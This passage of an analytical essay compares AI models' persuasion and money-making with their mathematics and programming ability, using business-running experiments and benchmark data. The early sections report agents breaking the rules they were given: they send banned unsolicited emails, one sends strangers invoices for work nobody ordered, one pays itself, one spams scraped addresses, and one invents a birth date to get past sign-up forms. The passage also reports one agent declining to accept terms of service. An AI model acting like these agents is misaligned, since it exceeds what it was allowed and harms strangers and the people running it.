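Astra came first by spending little and selling nothing. It had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, though 新浪财经's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Fable sold, among other things, same-day funeral programs and energy reports to builders.

Fable's five businesses lost $1,013 in total on revenue of $698, so they must have spent about $1,711, or $156 per sale, while an average sale brought in $63. Of the people who clicked on its advertisements, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same spending, revenue would have been:

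$698 × 4 ÷ 1.7 ≈ $1,642

That would almost cover the $1,711, although filling the extra orders would have cost money, and none of these figures include the cost of running the model. Few human founders would make a profit in three days, either. A fairer test would compare the model with people given the same money, tools and deadline.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 and 72 hours each. The rules banned unsolicited messages, but the models sent them anyway. They sent 2,797 emails in total and earned nothing, apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. When email providers began blocking Qwen 3.8, it sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. An earlier test, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, gave a model a working phone app to promote for a day. The app went from 61 users to 66 and made no new revenue.

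### What people supplied

| Test | Supplied by people |
|---|---|
| Project Deal | The goods, a $100 budget each, and the handover |
| Project Vend | Restocking, approval of purchases, and rescue from the onion contract and the false chief executive |
| Stockholm café | A $21,000 budget and the kitchen work |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | $1,000 per business, bank accounts, payment cards and web hosting |
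| Bottleneck Labs' seven models | $300 each, computers and accounts, and someone to stop the runs and cancel the invoices |

Agents can easily buy some of this help. Andon Labs charged its vending agents a fee for restocking, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), and Luna interviewed a store employee by phone. Agents have more trouble when a task requires a legal identity. GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Gemini 4 Neon invented a birth date to get past some sign-up forms, but Fable refused to invent one.

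### Whether money and influence feed each other

In principle, persuasion and economic productivity can strengthen each other. Money buys advertising to reach more people, and persuading them brings in more money. Experiments have confirmed several of these links separately. Models' persuasion earns money for others, as with the sponsored books and Meta's advertisements. An agent can pay to reach customers, as in the million-dollar test, where all 12 sales came through Google advertisements. It can also pay people for physical work.

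Nobody has yet shown the full cycle growing by itself. For that, each dollar an agent spends has to bring back more than a dollar. Fable's businesses brought back:

$698 ÷ $1,711 ≈ $0.41 per dollar spent

At a return of $0.41 per dollar, $1,000 shrinks to $410 after one round of reinvestment and about $170 after two. At $1.20 per dollar, it would grow to about $6,200 after ten rounds. A fairly small improvement in selling could therefore turn a shrinking business into a growing one. That growth would be limited, because later advertisements usually reach less interested people and competitors respond. The second phase of Project Vend made money, but only from a few office machines that people helped run.

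Using profits to influence people about something other than a purchase is still conjecture. If GPT-6 Astra's simulated $15,515 were real, it would pay for about 4,200 of the political chatbot conversations described earlier, at $3.68 each. If 5% of people changed their minds, those conversations would win about 210 votes.

Bad persuasion can also reverse the cycle. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and emailed them so often that one started a thread there to complain. By the end, its email service had capped the number of messages it could send, so it could reach fewer potential customers.

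## How the two abilities compare with mathematics, programming and other skills

Compared with skilled people, language models are strongest at mathematics. They rank about as high at persuading people in short typed exchanges as at programming, and much lower at open-ended paid work. It is therefore reasonable to count persuasion among their special strengths, but not yet economic productivity.

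### Why raw scores can't be compared

GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In the contest with human persuaders, AI moved opinions by about 13 points out of 100. The two figures can't be compared directly, because no persuader could achieve a shift of 100 points. That would require one short chat to turn every firm opponent of a policy into a firm supporter.

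Even within one skill, a benchmark can rank models without measuring how far apart they are. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts benchmarks with temperature scales, on which every degree is the same size. If a test asked for scientific breakthroughs, going from 0% to 1% would matter far more than going from 50% to 51%.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra scores 170 in mathematics, a record, and 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how a similar mathematics index works. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, from which models got which questions right:

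Chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 130 and GPT-5 got 150. A model with 170 is therefore as far ahead of GPT-5 as GPT-5 is of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Astra's two scores suggest how far it has moved beyond older models in each field, but no score corresponds to the ability of a good mathematician or a good programmer.

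Scores also depend on the setup. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles, when connected to the test through one piece of software and 99.9% through another.

A model's rank against skilled people doing the same task under stated conditions is still the most usable common measure, though a rough one.

### Mathematics

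According to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an internal OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem, which asks whether solutions to the equations for fluid motion always stay smooth or can break down. The problem has carried a $1 million prize since 2000, and none of the people who had tried to solve it had succeeded.

Tests with known answers are becoming too easy for language models. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a newer test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All of them were still open in August 2026, so any score above zero means solving a problem that nobody had solved by then. An AI has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. The problems are stated in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof.

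Judging a model's mathematical ability by famous proofs is generous, because this counts its best results and leaves out the problems it failed to solve, while the tests of paid work count every task. Even so, the evidence on persuasion and paid work includes nothing comparable to a proof that every expert had failed to find.

### Programming and time horizons

The best-known measure of programming ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals attempt each task, and its difficulty is the average time taken by those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and the researchers fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses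 50%. Epoch AI's index infers difficulty from other models' results, whereas METR mostly uses human results, so a time horizon is more informative about how models compare with humans.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

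When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, the best horizon was about 50 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold in a year:

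2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the coding and optimization tasks.

The growth rate is more reliable than the 27-hour estimate. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data under different assumptions about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error as large as the normal difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

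### Research judgment

METR's November update also included tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Language models are improving at this kind of work, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. There are too few of these tasks to estimate a doubling time.

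### The ranking

The table puts these results beside those on persuasion and paid work, roughly from the strongest performance to the weakest.

| Ability | Human comparison | Result | Setting | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Everyone who had tried the problem | AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem | One precise question | 2026 |
| Programming and optimization | Skilled professionals | AI usually matches or beats them | Self-contained tasks with checkable results | November 2026 |
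| Short typed persuasion | Elite debaters | AI moves opinions 4.6 points further | Chats with paid UK adults | 2025–26 |
| Short typed persuasion at human speed | Elite debaters after coaching | Tie | The same, with AI held to the debaters' message length and pace | 2025–26 |
| Single work products | Professionals from 44 occupations | GPT-5.2 wins or ties about 71% of the time | Full instructions and files | 2025 |
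| Whole freelance projects | The freelancers who did the work | AI does an acceptable job on 15.8% | A client's brief and files, no questions | July 2026 |
| Designing tests of AI | The standard of researchers who would use them | No useful designs | Researchers judge the designs | November 2026 |

The order within the top half is debatable. Typed persuasion could rank above programming, since AI beat champions at persuasion and working professionals at programming. But the top and bottom rows are far apart. Single work products and whole freelance projects both rank below the middle, and their results differ widely. A model that can write a good report often can't deliver a whole project, so "economic productivity" covers skills of very different strength.

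### What the ranking means for the advantage view

The advantage view correctly predicts that typed persuasion ranks near the top of language models' skills, but their results on whole projects do not fit it well. Clients pay well for such projects, and people have written a great deal about architecture, animation and product design, yet the best agent in the July test failed more than 80% of its projects.

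A defender could reply that these projects are heavily visual and need specialist software, so they lie outside what a model learns from text. This reply preserves the view by limiting it to work whose inputs and outputs are text. Even the narrower view has trouble with plans for testing an AI, which are written documents that appear in thousands of papers models have read. No model met the standard for employees on Epoch AI's own tasks either, and graphic design was only one of the five areas they covered.

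### What the ranking means for the feedback view

The feedback view predicts most of the results in the table. Models do best where a computer can check the answer, less well on reports that an expert has to read, and worst where even experts find quality hard to define.

Progress also appears to have been faster in mathematics and programming than in persuasion. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. Models trained to reason step by step improved two to three times as fast as others. Experiments have found only modest gains in persuasion from newer models.

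Typed persuasion is harder to explain, because AI beat champion debaters even though developers get only slow and noisy feedback on persuasion. This strength may be a by-product of learning facts for other purposes, which a model can then recite quickly to someone who is undecided about the monarchy. AI and the debaters tied at human speed, which suggests that quick recital matters a lot. But if this explanation is right, then the advantage view is partly right too, because a model can become very good at something without much direct practice.

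Another explanation is that human persuaders are easier to overtake. In the debate experiments, elite debaters moved opinions only 3.6 points further than random laypeople did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Human ability varies much more widely in mathematics, where most adults could not make any progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in a lifetime. Overtaking the best persuaders may therefore take much less improvement than overtaking the best mathematicians, and a ranking does not show this difference.

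Checkable answers also don't fully explain why models are better at some skills than others. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study, WeirdML V2, scores working code automatically but showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have trained models for such conditions, though Epoch AI had little early data for comparison. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* describes a search of METR's records for simple task features that predict where agents do well. The search found little support for any of them, which the author attributes mostly to limits of the method and data.

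### Work that depends on people being present

Work is usually called exposed to a technology if the technology could do it or considerably speed it up. In September 2026, Anthropic found that the work exposed to neither robots nor language models is highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack. We would expect the physical part of this finding, because language models are trained on text. The interpersonal part seems harder to reconcile with AI's high rank at persuasion, since nurses, teachers and social workers spend much of their day persuading people.

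AI's high rank in persuasion comes from short typed chats with strangers, so it may be a poor guide to persuasion in jobs where trust builds up in person. For example, a nurse who gets a frightened patient to stand up after an operation has looked after him for a week, can see that he is in pain and is holding his arm.

Exposure to AI also differs from actual use. An earlier Anthropic study, *Labor market impacts*, found that AI covered only a fraction of the work it feasibly could.

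### How far to trust the ranking

Researchers mostly test skills that are cheap to test. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. For skills where no program can score the answer, researchers also need expert judges or have to rely on an imperfect AI judge. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that most people in AI instead judge these skills from their daily experience with models.

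Which work gets tested also depends on the test designers' interests. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) deliberately left government, real estate and insurance out of their test of high-value work. Averaging the available tests would therefore not give a fair picture of all work.

A more serious problem is that the table compares tidy programming tasks with untidy freelance projects. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the same point using records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports an adjusted figure of about 16 minutes for the horizon of OpenAI's models on its staff's tasks, at an 80% success rate. Extrapolating from METR's tests gave almost nine hours, 33 times as long. Some of the gap may come from requests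 that nobody could have completed as written, but OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on employees' real tasks.

If programming ranks much lower in real jobs than on well-defined tasks, part of the gap between programming and freelance work comes from the conditions rather than the skill. Persuasion also varies with conditions. Models beat champions in a paid chat but barely moved opinions through eight weeks of passing remarks. A fair comparison would put typed persuasion beside well-defined programming tasks, and freelance projects beside software work inside a firm. Persuasion would still rank high, but paid work would stand out less as a weakness.

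The human comparison groups differ too. The people METR timed for its earlier tasks had about five years' experience on average and were new to each project, so someone who knew the code would probably have been faster. GDPval's professionals had 14 years' experience and wrote tasks based on their own jobs. The programming row may therefore overstate AI's ability relative to humans more than the row on single work products does. The debaters were among the best in the world at spoken rather than typed debate.

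Persuasion also has some of the oldest evidence, because experiments that recruit thousands of people are slow, and few teams run them. The debaters faced models released by the spring of 2026, while the results on programming include models from that autumn. If persuasion had improved as fast as programming since then, models would probably now beat the debaters at human speed instead of tying with them. But earlier generations of models differed little in persuasiveness, which makes such fast improvement less likely.
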